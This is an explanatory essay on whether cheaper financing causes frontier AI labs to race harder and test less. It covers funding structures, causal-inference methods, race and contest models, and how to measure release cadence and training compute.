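# Does Easier Money Make AI Companies Race Harder? How the Causal Claim Can Be Tested

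## What does it mean to say that money speeds up the AI race?

A frontier lab is a company that trains some of the most capable AI models of its time. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI are the best-known American examples. Training these models takes huge numbers of specialised chips, data centres to house them and electricity to run them, and several of the labs pay for this mostly with outside funding. Each lab also tries to match or beat its rivals' latest release. Many people think that abundant investment makes the labs hurry and test less, and that a market crash would slow them down. Benjamin Todd (2024), in *AI stocks could crash. And this could have implications for AI safety*, gave a cautious version of this view, saying that a crash could cause "a modest lengthening of AI timelines", meaning that very powerful AI would arrive somewhat later.

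We can use the name "capital-accelerant hypothesis" for the belief that easier financing causes frontier labs to compete more intensely than they otherwise would. "Financing" means how much outside money a company can raise, at what price and on what terms. We can judge intensity by a lab's speed, spending and prices, and by how much care it takes before a release.

### The claim and its two links

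To say that money speeds up the AI race is to say that a given lab in a given year would have released its models later, trained smaller ones or tested them for longer if financing had been tighter and all else had been equal. Testing this claim means comparing what happened with what would have happened under tighter financing. "All else" includes the state of research, the supply of chips and power, the law and, above all, people's beliefs about where AI is heading. The claim is hard to test mainly because financing rarely tightens without those beliefs changing too.

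Release dates, model size and testing time don't always change together. A lab short of money might train a smaller model and release it sooner, because smaller models take less time to train. The effect also depends on whose financing tightens, so one company's failed fundraising is a poor guide to what a general crash would do. If investors desert a single lab, its rivals carry on, and that lab may either slow down or rush out a product to win the investors back. A general crash tightens financing for every lab, so each also has less to fear from the others.

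Two links connect money to a lab's behaviour. The spending link runs from financing conditions to how much the lab spends. The conduct link runs from that spending to what the lab does, meaning when it releases a model, how large a model it trains, and how long it tests. The effect of money on behaviour is roughly the product of these two effects. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a lab that raises $10 billion less spends $6 billion less, and that each $1 billion reduction in spending delays its next model by two days. Raising $10 billion less then delays the model by twelve days. If the delay per billion is zero, the model is not delayed, however much the lab's spending falls.

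The conduct link could well be that weak. Gan (2026) describes in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* how a lab divides its computing power between serving customers, research on stronger models and safety research. A lab that rents another $10 billion worth of chips and uses them all to serve customers has spent more without bringing its next model any closer. If it uses the chips for safety research, the extra money may even make it more careful. Money that does go to research on stronger models may speed up progress less than expected. Gan assumes that quadrupling research compute only doubles the pace of progress at a given level of capability. He has not measured that figure, but diminishing returns are plausible.

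Money can also affect a lab's conduct without changing how much it spends. A lab about to sell shares has a reason to bring a release forward to impress buyers, and a test that tracked only spending would miss this effect.

### Who pays for frontier AI

The largest technology companies can draw on retained profits. Ramzanali (2026), in *After the AI Crash*, a Vanderbilt University policy paper, puts the expected 2026 capital spending of Alphabet, Microsoft, Amazon, Meta and Oracle at about $700 billion. Ramzanali notes that all five have substantial cash but have also turned to debt because the spending is so large. Alphabet, which owns Google DeepMind, and Meta train frontier models themselves.

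OpenAI and Anthropic have no older, profitable business to fund their AI work. Ramzanali put their 2025 revenues at $13 billion and $4 billion, respectively, and reported that OpenAI expected negative cash flow until 2030. Sales have since grown very fast. Anthropic's annualised revenue (recent sales scaled up to a full year) rose from about $9 billion at the end of 2025 to more than $47 billion by May 2026, according to *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026), a case study by the research group Epoch AI. Even so, *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) treats external investment as the main source of the money the labs spend.

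Some of that investment comes in venture rounds, in which a company sells shares privately to chosen investors. In late October 2026, OpenAI was seeking about $20 billion this way, $10 billion less than its original target, because some investors had reduced their commitments (Dina, *OpenAI funding round target cut to $20bn as investors pull back*, 2026). A company can also sell shares to the public. Anthropic did so in November 2026, offering 980 million shares at $83 each (ABC News, *Anthropic pulled off the biggest IPO ever*, 2026). The sale raised $81.3 billion (CBS News, *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO*, 2026), beating the record of about $75 billion that SpaceX, the owner of xAI, had set in June.

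Debt has become just as important, though its workings are less familiar. Epoch AI traced one arrangement that gives Anthropic the use of more than a gigawatt's worth of Google's AI chips without having to buy them. A company created for the purpose borrows up to $34.5 billion from investors, buys the chips and leases them to Anthropic for five years. Anthropic's lease payments service the debt. Broadcom, a supplier that profits when more of these chips go into use, has promised to cover part of the loss on $30 billion of the debt if Anthropic stops paying. The largest guaranteed portion pays lenders 5.75 percent interest, while the $4.5 billion without a guarantee pays 8.5 percent. The lenders Broadcom protects are also repaid first, so the 2.75-point gap is an upper limit on how much its guarantee lowers the interest rate. A similar scheme raised about $15.2 billion for data centres at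 five sites, with Google backing the rent payments.

Other investors own the buildings. Macquarie (2026) announced in August that its funds and its partner GIC would own data centres and lease them to Anthropic under long-term agreements. Suppliers also buy shares in their customers. *Anthropic, OpenAI fight for compute* describes a deal in which Anthropic buys chips from AMD and AMD invests up to $5 billion in Anthropic. It also mentions reported talks about Nvidia guaranteeing hundreds of billions of dollars of credit for an OpenAI data centre in Ohio. Ramzanali calls the share purchases circular financing and warns that a problem at one company could spread quickly to the rest.

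"Tighter money" can mean several things. A fall in share prices hurts a lab that is about to sell shares, and a rise in interest rates hurts one that is about to borrow. A lab can also lose its guarantor through no fault of its own, if lenders come to doubt Broadcom or Nvidia.

### When a shortage of money matters

None of this affects a lab's plans unless the lab faces a binding financing constraint, meaning it would do more if it could raise more money on normal terms. Apple is the standard example of a company without this constraint. It held more than $250 billion in cash in 2017 and had no good way to invest it, as a reader pointed out in a discussion under Todd's essay. Another $50 billion would not have improved the iPhone, and losing that much would probably not have made it worse.

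Frontier labs may be in Apple's position. Epoch AI concluded in August 2026 that financing was unlikely to be the binding constraint on computing power in the near term. Its best evidence is that Anthropic announced a $50 billion building programme when its annualised revenue was below $9 billion, and lenders financed nearly all of it, much of it before revenue rose sharply. Other things were scarce, including sites with a large power connection and the permits to build. Where power is the bottleneck, easier money mainly raises the price of good sites.

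That is a strong case, but it concerns one lab during a period of very rapid growth, and most of the loans relied on the credit of Broadcom or Google. Epoch AI's own forecast of larger deals depended on the labs and the market continuing to grow. Within three months OpenAI had lowered its fundraising target, but we would need to know what it gave up as a result to tell whether a lack of money constrained it. Anthropic did not take its investors for granted either. When it filed the first papers for its share sale in June, Anthropic (2026) wrote that the offering would "depend on market conditions and other factors". Quite possibly, funding constrains one lab but not another in the same month.

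Even when a lack of money constrains AI companies, the effect may take a long time to appear. Todd remarked in the same discussion that past investment has already "baked in" much of the coming growth in computing power, so a cut in capital spending might have no effect for a couple of years. Anthropic's lenders, for example, release the money for its chip loan in about 16 stages as the equipment arrives, with some $24 billion due out by summer 2027. The month after a crash would therefore be too early to look for a slowdown.

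### What people expect from a crash

Todd's argument for a modest delay rests on the spending link. In a crash, start-ups without revenue would struggle to raise venture money, and some would fail. He thought a crash quite likely, if only because technology shares are so volatile. By his figures, Nvidia, the leading maker of AI chips, had about a 15 percent chance of losing more than half its value in any year. He also thought a crash could come while the models kept improving, for instance because businesses were slow to adopt them. But share prices can collapse without investment falling much, Todd wrote, since the biggest data-centre owners have revenues that do not swing with the business cycle. He later found this less convincing, once much more of the spending relied on debt.

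Anton Leicht, in *Bubble Politics*, expects a smaller effect. He grants that a burst bubble would lower the labs' valuations, reduce their access to chips and lead some staff to leave. But he considers the funding for the next few years' data centres mostly committed, and he describes many of the people at the labs as "missionaries not mercenaries", who want to build advanced AI whether or not it is currently making them rich. The committed funding would only delay the effect until the commitments run out. The staff's motivation could matter in any year, because it can keep a team together when money is short, but the team would still need money for chips and power.

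Other writers are more interested in the political effects of a crash. Hendrix (2026), in *What to Do If the AI Bubble Bursts*, introduced Ramzanali as someone who sees a crash as a significant policy opportunity. Ramzanali wants Congress to prepare reforms now, including utility-style regulation and a new digital regulator, so that it can pass them when a crash comes. If he is right, labs might be more restrained after a crash because of new laws rather than a lack of money, even if the capital-accelerant hypothesis is false. He expects companies to halt data-centre construction and pause research spending, but he wants the government to turn stranded data centres into a public cloud and keep some AI research going, so his programme is not a plan for slowing AI down.

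Leicht disagrees about the politics. He argues that people who have predicted fast AI progress would lose credibility in a crash, AI developers most of all. Policies to promote AI would suffer, and so would proposals against catastrophic risks, which often depend on legislators believing in that progress, but he expects cruder, populist measures against AI to become more attractive. Internationally, Chatham House's *How an AI bubble bursting could erode US tech dominance* (2025) suggests that China could benefit from an American crash in the long term, in which case tighter money might change who leads the race without ending it.

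Vanderbilt Law School's *Congress should start planning for a potential AI crash* comes closest to arguing that scarce money could make labs less careful. It argues that a crash would make companies look for more extractive ways to make money, just as the dot-com bubble hastened advertising based on surveillance. That argument concerns the treatment of customers and workers. A similar argument could easily be made about safety, that a lab short of cash would cut testing time to get a product on sale, but it seems to have no prominent advocate in print. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) offers some indirect support. Participants ran a stylised race against a rival and chose the unsafe option more often when they were behind. Being behind is not the same as being short of money, though a lab that cannot raise money may well end up behind. The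 researchers also found the pattern in exploratory analysis and warn against reading their associations as causal.

Abundant funding might make some labs more careful. *Meek Models Shall Inherit the Earth* (2025) describes how a safety-minded organisation that invests very heavily could get highly capable systems well before they become widespread, and use the interval for safety research. This works only if the money goes to such a lab and the lab does use its lead for safety. It fails if investors fund five rivals equally, because none of them gains a lead.

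### Telling cause from coincidence

These disagreements are about cause and effect, and economists have a small set of tools for such questions. A pizza shop that pays its riders a bonus for each delivery can illustrate them. The owner wonders whether a bigger bonus makes the riders go faster, so she needs to know how fast the same riders would have gone on the same evening with the smaller bonus. She can never observe this counterfactual, so she has to find a stand-in for it.

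Her records show that riders go fastest on the evenings when the bonus is highest. But she raises the bonus on busy evenings, when riders hurry anyway because orders are piling up. Busyness is a confounder, a third factor that affects both the supposed cause and the supposed effect. For frontier labs, the most likely confounder is capability-driven expectations, the beliefs about future progress that people form as they watch models improve. An impressive new model makes investors more willing to fund labs and makes rival labs push harder, so funding and speed would rise together even if money had no effect on speed. One participant in the forum discussion *If an AI financial bubble popped, how much would that change* made the same distinction, saying that finance can be an input to AI progress or merely an indicator of it.

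Now suppose that a payroll error doubles the bonus for a week. Because the error had nothing to do with how busy the shop was, the week is a natural experiment, in which an event outside the researcher's control changes the cause for reasons unrelated to the outcome. Or suppose that each rider draws a coloured ticket at the start of a shift, and that red tickets carry a higher bonus. The ticket is an instrument, a source of variation that affects speed only through the bonus. The method fails if the ticket affects speed in any other way. If red tickets also came with newer bicycles, the owner would mistake the effect of the bicycles for the effect of the money.

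An event study compares behaviour just before and just after a dated piece of news. For example, the owner could announce a higher bonus at six o'clock and compare the half hours before and after. This works if nothing else happened at six. With the labs, other events seldom leave such a clear comparison. In September 2026, weeks before the news of OpenAI's smaller funding round, Anthropic's chief executive Dario Amodei called on AI companies, including his own, to slow down. *Big AI wants to slow down AI research* (EconoTimes, 2026) asked whether this was a safety pause or a strategic retreat. A lab that slowed down that autumn might have done so because it was worried about danger, short of money, or both.

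The owner can get a better estimate with a second branch. Riders at the branch with the new bonus speed up from 20 to 23 kilometres an hour. Riders at the other branch, where the bonus stayed the same, speed up from 20 to 22 because the rain has stopped. Difference-in-differences subtracts the second change from the first, which gives an estimated bonus effect of 1 kilometre an hour instead of 3. The method assumes that both branches would have changed by the same amount without the new bonus. Applied to AI, it might compare a lab funded by outside money with one funded by its parent company's profits.

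As of early December 2026, no published study appears to have used any of these tools to estimate the whole chain for frontier labs, from financing conditions through spending to conduct. Gan calculates how much faster competing labs move than they would under a common rule, but in that model computing power doubles every six months regardless of what investors do. A lack of data partly explains the gap. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* reports that figures on the computing power used in training have been scarce since 2024, that there are hardly any estimates of what labs spend on data, and that revenue figures are infrequent.

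## What do models of races predict when money gets cheaper?

Without direct estimates, we can still use economic models to work out what to look for. In a model, we can make money cheaper and hold everything else fixed, which nobody can do with real labs. But models include money in different places, and some well-known ones leave it out.

### A race without money

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models several teams competing to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a random level of skill between zero and a maximum, µ, and chooses a level of safety between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Its score is its skill minus its safety, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's AI works with a probability equal to the team's safety level, and otherwise causes a disaster. Enmity, e, measures how much a team minds losing to a rival, from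 0, where it does not care who wins, to 1, where a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

Armstrong and colleagues looked for a Nash equilibrium, a set of choices from which no team would gain by changing its own choice alone. If no team knows anyone's skill, including its own, all n teams choose the same safety level:

s = µ / (en), or 1 if that is smaller.

With µ = 1 and e = 1, increasing the number of teams from two to five lowers the safety level each team chooses from 0.5 to 0.2 and raises the chance of disaster from 50 to 80 percent.

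The teams in this model have no budgets and pay nothing for effort. Money could matter only indirectly, most obviously by changing the number of teams. If easier funding brings in more teams, the formula predicts less safety. The exception is when each team knows its own skill but not its rivals', and skill matters a great deal. Then only unskilled teams cut corners on safety, and the winner of a large field is rarely unskilled. With e = 0.5 and µ = 4, the chance of disaster is 4.7 percent with two teams and 4.0 percent with five.

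### Putting a price on effort

To see how cheaper money changes effort, we need a model in which effort costs something. In a standard contest, n labs compete for a prize worth V. Each chooses an amount of effort, x, and pays c for each unit. We can think of effort as the computing power a lab uses to develop its next model, and of c as the full cost of that computing power, including interest. A lab's chance of winning is its share of X, the total effort of all the labs, so its expected profit is

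V(x/X) − cx.

One more unit of effort raises the lab's chance of winning by (X − x)/X². The lab keeps adding effort until the value of that extra chance, V(X − x)/X², has fallen to c. If all the labs are alike, X equals nx, and a little algebra gives each lab's effort:

x = (n − 1)V / (n²c).

Each lab wins with probability 1/n and spends cx, which leaves it an expected profit of V/n².

In a race with five labs, a prize of 100 and a unit cost of 1, each lab chooses an effort of 16 and expects a profit of 4. If tighter financing raises the unit cost to 1.1, effort falls to 14.5. But each lab still spends 16, because 14.5 units at the higher price cost as much as 16 did before. A researcher who looked only at spending would conclude that tighter money had no effect, though every lab was using 9 percent less computing power. A test of the capital-accelerant hypothesis therefore has to measure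 compute as well as spending.

A 10 percent rise in the unit cost would take a large financial shock. The guaranteed part of Anthropic's chip loan carries 5.75 percent interest, and the unguaranteed part carries 8.5 percent. Moving from the lower rate to the higher one raises the equal yearly payments on a five-year loan by only about 8 percent, because most of each payment repays the price of the chips. The unit cost rises by even less, because it also includes electricity and salaries, which don't change.

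Financing also affects how many labs take part. Suppose that entering the race costs a fixed 4, for a research team and a first cluster of chips. Five labs enter, because each expects a profit of 4, just enough to cover entry, and a sixth lab would lower that to 2.8. If tighter financing raises both the entry cost and the unit cost by 10 percent, five labs can no longer cover the entry cost of 4.4, so one leaves. The remaining four each raise their effort from 16 to 17 because they have fewer rivals, but total effort falls from 80 to 68.

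This makes the hypothesis harder to test. A study of only the surviving labs would find that tighter money made them race harder, a study of the whole industry would find that it reduced total effort, and both would be correct. If the best-funded lab determines how fast the frontier advances, the survivors' effort may matter more than the total.

A binding financing constraint works differently from a higher price. In the earlier example with five labs and a unit cost of 1, if investors will give two of the labs only 10 each, those two spend all they have. The other three face weaker competition and raise their effort from 16 to 18.5, while total effort falls from 80 to 75.5. A limit of 20 would change nothing, since no lab wanted to spend more than 16. The number of rivals matters too. In a race between two labs, each would choose an effort of 25. If one can afford only 16, the other reduces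 its effort slightly, to 24, because it can stay ahead with less effort.

Interest rates also change what the prize is worth today. When the rate rises from 5 to 10 percent, a prize five years away loses 21 percent of its present value. In the five-lab contest, effort and spending both fall by the same 21 percent, from 16 to 12.7, even if no lab leaves. For labs whose profits are years away, this effect could easily be larger than the effect of costlier borrowing for chips.

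However, this contest model assumes that the date of the prize is fixed. If a lab can bring the date forward by working faster, a higher interest rate also gives it a reason to hurry. At a rate of 5 percent, a year's delay reduces the prize's present value by about 5 percent. At 10 percent, the reduction is about 9 percent. A higher rate therefore makes the prize less attractive but increases the loss from delay, and the net effect on how hard the lab races depends on how much control it has over the date.

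### Debt and over-investment

*The AI investment race* (2026), a July working paper from the Bank for International Settlements (BIS), which serves the world's central banks, models a more developed version of the contest. Firms compete over time for a few dominant positions. Each firm's investment reduces its rivals' chances, but no firm takes that harm into account. The same happens in the simple contest, where five labs together spend 80 to decide who gets a prize of 100. In the BIS model, firms therefore commit more capital than the technology's returns to society can justify.

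The firms pay for some of this with debt and some with circular financing, in which suppliers buy stakes in their customers. Both let firms commit money early and gain a head start, but they also make a crash more likely and more damaging. AI chips are specialised, so a firm that has to sell them in a downturn can expect a low price, and the resulting losses grow with its debt. One firm's failure can then spread to others through their stakes in each other.

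*The AI investment race* calibrates its model with company accounts and disclosed deals, and estimates investment at about 1.5 times the efficient level in its conservative baseline. The estimate rises to about three times the efficient level where demand is less elastic, meaning that customers buy little more when prices fall.

The BIS's *Annual Economic Report 2026* uses the same kind of model to compare two scenarios. In the good scenario, firms receive all the revenue they hoped for. In the bad scenario, productivity is 50 percent lower and investors withdraw part of the financing. The sector's surplus, meaning its revenue after investment and debt payments, shrinks as firms commit more capital, and it can turn negative in the bad scenario.

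This supports part of the capital-accelerant hypothesis, because debt and circular financing help firms invest sooner. But the figure of 1.5 compares actual investment with an efficient level, not investment under easy money with investment under tight money. Rivalry over the prize would cause over-investment even among firms with plenty of their own cash, so we can't infer that a credit squeeze would remove the excess. The estimate also covers only the spending link, since the extra data centres may simply serve customers. Easy money may speed up the race for a few years and then slow it, because the model predicts that a larger boom ends in a deeper bust.

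### When dearer money speeds labs up

Two models from autumn 2026 focus on how fast labs choose to go when speed is dangerous. Both leave out the cost of effort, and in both a higher discount rate favours speed.

*Cooperating Against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two firms that can develop AI at any speed from a complete pause to a maximum. Safety knowledge advances at its own steady rate, slower than that maximum. Once the leading firm's capability gets ahead of safety knowledge, both firms risk a disaster that would end their profits. Until a disaster happens, each firm's profit rises with its own capability and falls with its rival's.

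If the danger is low, both firms race. If it is high enough, racing regardless of the rival is no longer an equilibrium, and the firms can advance only as fast as safety does, which Fudenberg and Koh call pacing. At intermediate levels of danger, both outcomes are possible. In one of their examples, a leader facing a rival determined to keep racing gets a payoff of 0.3448 if it races at once and 0.3396 if it slows down, but it would gain by slowing down if the rival did the same. Firms in this position could switch from racing to pacing without any change in their funding if they came to trust each other, which the calls for restraint in September 2026 were meant to encourage.

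Patient firms find pacing easier to sustain because racing becomes more dangerous as firms get further ahead of safety, and patient firms give more weight to those later dangers. If investors demand higher returns, firms will probably discount the future more heavily, which makes racing more likely. This is the opposite of what the capital-accelerant hypothesis predicts. The effect disappears if the danger jumps at the safety threshold and then stays constant, because each additional month of racing is then no more dangerous than the last.

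Development costs the firms in Fudenberg and Koh's model nothing, so doubling the price of chips would change nothing in the model, and neither would halving all profits at every date. Fudenberg and Koh set out to explain when rivals can restrain themselves, and their result on patience covers only one effect of tighter money.

Gan puts numbers on a similar argument. Three labs choose how much of their computing power to spend on capability research, and each will accept another month's delay only if it reduces the accumulated danger by enough. Gan calls the required reduction a hurdle, and a higher hurdle means a faster race. Its formula is

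Nr + κ(N − 1)π,

where N is the number of labs, r is the monthly discount rate, κ measures how much a head start improves a lab's odds of winning, and π is the prize's share of the industry's total value. In his baseline the hurdle is 8.3 percent a month. Discounting supplies 0.25 points of this. Another 0.5 comes from each lab counting only a third of the danger that its own speed adds, and the remaining 7.5 from competition for the prize.

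The race in Gan's model runs from AI that can automate machine-learning engineering to AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. The discount rate is equivalent to 3 percent a year. Raising it to 8 percent lifts the hurdle to 9.5, so more expensive money speeds the labs up somewhat, but the number of labs matters far more.

| Labs in the race | Computing power spent on research | Length of the race | Chance of catastrophe |
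|---|---|---|---|
| Two | 11% | 27.7 months | 53% |
| Three | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
| Four | 95% | 14.6 months | 81% |

If a crash drove one of three labs out of business, Gan's figures would imply a much slower and safer race. But the figures are not forecasts. He took the 75 percent from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and chose κ so that three labs would spend half their computing power on research. He also assumes that each lab has its own computing power, which disappears if the lab fails, whereas rivals would probably take over the lab's chips after a real bankruptcy.

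A crash might also make winning less valuable. Cutting every payoff by the same proportion has no effect in Gan's model, because the labs have no costs to weigh against their payoffs. But the effect is large when he cuts only the winner's advantage. If the prize's share of industry value falls from a half to a quarter, the labs reduce research from 50 to 8 percent of their computing power, and the chance of catastrophe falls to 49 percent. Because computing power grows on a fixed schedule in the model, the model cannot show labs buying fewer chips, which is the effect most believers in the hypothesis have in mind.

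### How people behave when they are losing

These models assume that labs calculate their best move, but people who fear losing might behave differently. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* offers some evidence about this. Of the 471 people recruited online, 340 completed the experiment. Each person played a company racing against one other. In every round, a Safe choice moved the company forward one step, while an Unsafe choice moved it 1.5 steps and paid more immediately. The race lasted at least five rounds and then had a 20 percent chance of ending after each further round.

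The company in front at the end won a prize of 100 units, but a winner who had made Unsafe choices could lose everything in a setback. The risk of a setback grew with the share of Unsafe choices, up to a maximum of 10, 60 or 90 percent, depending on the group. Before collecting any data, the researchers registered two main predictions. They expected people to play more safely when the maximum was 90 percent than when it was 60, and they expected people's general attitude to risk to help explain their choices. The results supported neither prediction. The researchers added the 10 percent group later, and people in it chose Unsafe more often than people in the other two groups.

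The clearest pattern in the exploratory analysis is that players imitated their rivals. The odds that a player would choose Unsafe were about 1.8 to 2.4 times as high after a rival chose Unsafe, depending on the statistical model.

The evidence about falling behind is much weaker. After a round in which both players had chosen Safe, those further behind were more likely to choose Unsafe, but this effect was barely statistically significant in one model (p = 0.048) and not significant in another (p = 0.113). After a player's own Unsafe choice, being further behind was estimated to make Unsafe less likely, as it was in a simpler model that assumed one average effect for all situations. This is probably because Unsafe choices move players ahead, so the players in front include many who favour Unsafe anyway.

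The link to funding is even weaker, because every player in the experiment could always afford either choice. A more direct test would give randomly chosen players a smaller budget, or make them keep a minimum balance to stay in the race.

### Why the effect on safety could go either way

Tighter money could affect a lab's conduct through at least four channels, and they do not all point in the same direction.

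| Channel | Speed when money tightens | Safety when money tightens |
|---|---|---|
| Effort | Labs use less computing power, but a higher discount rate may make them hurry | More time for testing if the labs slow down |
| Entry | Total effort falls, but each surviving lab may work harder | Usually better, because each lab has fewer rivals |
| Survival pressure | Weak labs may rush a release to win customers or investors | Worse, if they cut testing to do it |
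| Money for safety work | Little direct effect | Worse if labs cut safety budgets, unless customers pay for safety |

Debt can create survival pressure even when managers are calm. *The AI investment race* cites a 1986 article by James Brander and Tracy Lewis, who showed that debt can make firms compete more aggressively, because shareholders keep the gains from a gamble while lenders bear some of the losses. Suppose a lab owes 100. A careful launch will bring in 110 for certain, while a rushed launch has an equal chance of bringing in 180 or 20. The rushed launch brings in less on average, but it leaves shareholders with an average of 40 after lenders are paid, compared with 10 from the careful launch. A lab that borrowed heavily while money was easy could therefore become reckless once its income disappoints.

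Rivals may add to the pressure on a firm that is short of cash. In a 1990 article that the BIS paper also cites, Patrick Bolton and David Scharfstein considered a firm whose backers will stop funding it if its results are poor. A richer competitor then has a reason to compete harder to make those results poor. There is more evidence from older industries than from AI on whether firms short of cash cut corners.

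The effect of money on safety work is also hard to predict. *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI* (2023) models competing developers whose performance and safety both improve with computing power. Whether cheaper inputs make the developers safer depends on which of the two improves faster. In several of its scenarios, cheaper inputs increase safety, so more expensive inputs would reduce it. Who gets the money also matters. A large enough subsidy to one developer can increase safety by discouraging its rivals from risky competition, but a general fall in prices does not have that effect.

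A lab might protect its safety budget because safety brings in revenue. *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (2026) describes a provider whose business customers bear costs when a model is unsafe, so they will pay more for access to a safer one. Competition among those customers generally leads the provider to invest more in safety. A lab that badly needs revenue would then have good reason to keep testing for failures that hurt its customers, but less reason to guard against dangers to everyone else.

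Safety research also needs computing power, which a lab must take from some other use. Gan (2026), in *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, compares taking it from customers with taking it from capability research. In his baseline, taking it from customers, mostly early on, cuts the chance of catastrophe from 75 to 51 percent. This would presumably be hard for a lab that depends on its customers' fees to survive. Extra safety work can also encourage labs to speed up. In Gan's model of the three-lab race, raising every lab's safety share from 5 to 25 percent of computing power makes the race less dangerous, and the labs respond by raising capability research from 50 to 75 percent. The chance of catastrophe still falls, but only to 54 percent.

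In Armstrong and colleagues' formula, s = µ/(en), these effects can easily cancel out. With five teams, µ = 1 and enmity (e) of 0.6, safety is 0.33. If tighter money removes one team and changes nothing else, safety rises to 0.42. But tighter money may also make losing worse, because a lab that loses can no longer raise enough to try again. If we represent this by raising enmity to 0.9, safety falls to 0.28, below the original 0.33. A 25 percent increase in enmity, to 0.75, is enough to cancel the benefit of having one fewer rival.

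## How can the intensity of competition be measured?

Researchers need to measure speed and care separately, because tighter money could make a lab both slower and less careful. They can count releases, estimate computing power, collect reports of testing time, track prices and rankings, and compare versions of published safety rules. Any of these measures can change for reasons unrelated to competition.

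### Counting releases

Release cadence, the time between a lab's successive major releases, is the easiest measure to collect because labs announce their models. Deciding which releases count as major is harder. Anthropic, for example, sells its Claude models in several sizes (from smallest to largest, Haiku, Sonnet, Opus and, since June 2026, Fable) and updates them at different times. Anthropic's *Release notes* (2026) give dates for 15 launches between August 2025 and October 2026 but omit Fable 5.2, which came out on 9 November. Adding Fable 5.2 and the first Claude 4 models, which Epoch AI dates to 22 May 2025, makes 17 release dates.

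| What counts as a release | Release dates | Median gap |
|---|---|---|
| Every numbered version | 17 | 28.5 days |
| New generations (4, 4.5, 5 and 5.5) | 4 | 130 days |
| Whole-number generations (4 and 5) | 2 | 383 days (a single gap) |

The answer differs by a factor of more than four between the first two rows and by a factor of thirteen between the first and last. Even the omission of Fable 5.2 matters, since without it the first median would be 24 days.

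The choice also affects whether Anthropic appears to have sped up. If every version counts, the median gap between releases was 48.5 days in the year to 28 May 2026 and 21 days after that. The three gaps between generations, of 130, 253 and 105 days, are too few and too uneven to show a trend. Much of the apparent acceleration comes from Anthropic updating more sizes of model. Three of its four launches between 1 September and 7 October were of models cheaper than its flagship.

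OpenAI's version numbers are no easier to use. The software-tracking site endoflife.date lists eight OpenAI models released between 29 September and 19 November 2026. Two of them generate images, and only GPT-6.2 Astra was a new version of the flagship. Counting version numbers can also miss changes. In February 2026, OpenAI updated GPT-5.2 Instant to improve its style and quality but kept the same version number (OpenAI, 2026).

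One approach is to count only the important models, as SwiftAlerts' *Plotting AI model release cadence* (2026) did. It counted six major releases in the year to June 2026 for Anthropic, five for OpenAI, four for Google, two for the Chinese lab DeepSeek and none for Meta. But Meta had released Muse Spark in April, and Epoch AI scored it about level with Google's Gemini 3.5 Flash. Anyone relying on the count would wrongly conclude that Meta had dropped out of the race.

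A lab can also release models faster because better tools have made its engineers more productive, which could happen even if it had no rivals. Anthropic's engineers use Claude to write software for training and testing the next Claude, and OpenAI credited GPT-5.3-Codex with helping to create itself. Ethan Mollick, who writes about AI, suggested that labs whose models help build their successors should release models more and more often. SwiftAlerts checked this and found the acceleration at both Anthropic and OpenAI, but acknowledged that more funding, better management or a decision to release more often would also fit the data.

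The timing of releases may help to distinguish the effects of rivalry from those of better tools. Anthropic released Opus 4.6 on 5 February 2026, the same day that OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex. Better tools don't explain why two labs would choose the same day, but coincidence might. With 17 Anthropic release dates in about 540 days, an OpenAI launch on a random day has a 3 percent chance of matching one, and OpenAI's many launches make at least one match more likely. To attribute the timing to rivalry, a study would have to show that labs release models soon after their rivals more often than they would by chance.

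We can also measure the speed of progress without counting releases. The Epoch Capabilities Index combines many tests of language models into one score. Epoch AI estimates that the best score has risen by about 14 points a year since September 2024, when OpenAI released its first reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. Models without this ability have improved by 6 points a year. When a lab splits one large improvement into three small releases, a graph of record-setting models gains extra data points and progress can look faster. To check for this, Epoch AI also draws a straight line between successive records and reads off a value for each day. A steeper line would mean faster progress, whatever the cause.

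### Training compute

Training compute is the number of calculations a lab performs to train a model. For frontier language models, it has grown about fivefold a year since 2020, doubling every 5.2 months, according to Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026, last updated in November). Elsewhere, Epoch AI reports a 90 percent confidence interval of fourfold to sixfold growth a year.

Counting calculations instead of dollars avoids the problem in the contest model, where spending stayed the same while effort fell. The cost of training has grown by about 3.5 times a year, more slowly than compute, and better chips roughly account for the difference. Epoch AI estimates that chip performance per dollar has risen by 49 percent a year since 2023. Together, these rates imply that compute has grown by about 5.2 times a year (3.5 × 1.49).

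The fivefold figure is of little use for studying a particular crash because it summarises about six years of data and can't show whether growth slowed in, for example, the spring of 2025. Recent data are also poor because labs rarely publish how much compute they use. Epoch AI's table of model scores lists an estimate of 6.6 × 10²⁵ calculations for GPT-5 (August 2025) and labels it speculative. It lists no estimate for GPT-5.1, 5.2, 5.4 or 5.5.

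Training compute can also be a bad guide to how hard a lab is competing. Grok 4, which xAI released a month before GPT-5, took about 5 × 10²⁶ calculations to train, more than seven times as many as GPT-5. Yet GPT-5 scored slightly higher on the index, at 150.0 against 147.1. Both compute estimates are speculative, but a gap this large would probably remain even if they were well off. Ranking the labs by training compute would have put xAI far ahead of OpenAI that summer.

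Labs use computing power for much more than the training run that produces a finished model. They also use it for experiments to decide how to train the model, and for inference, which means running models for users. Suppose a lab has 100 units of computing power and uses 40 for its main training run. A year later it has 200 units but still uses 40, now 20 percent of the total, for its main training run. The extra 100 units may have gone to experiments, which bring the next model closer, or to inference, which does not.

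To judge effort, we therefore need to know how each lab divides its chips. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) announced estimates of the computing power that five leading developers use for research, training and inference. These are outsiders' estimates, but they reflect effort better than the size of a single training run does. Epoch AI had earlier estimated that at the end of 2025 OpenAI was using 10 to 15 percent of the world's working AI computing power, and that the five developers together were probably using less than half, which suggests how much room the labs have to expand.

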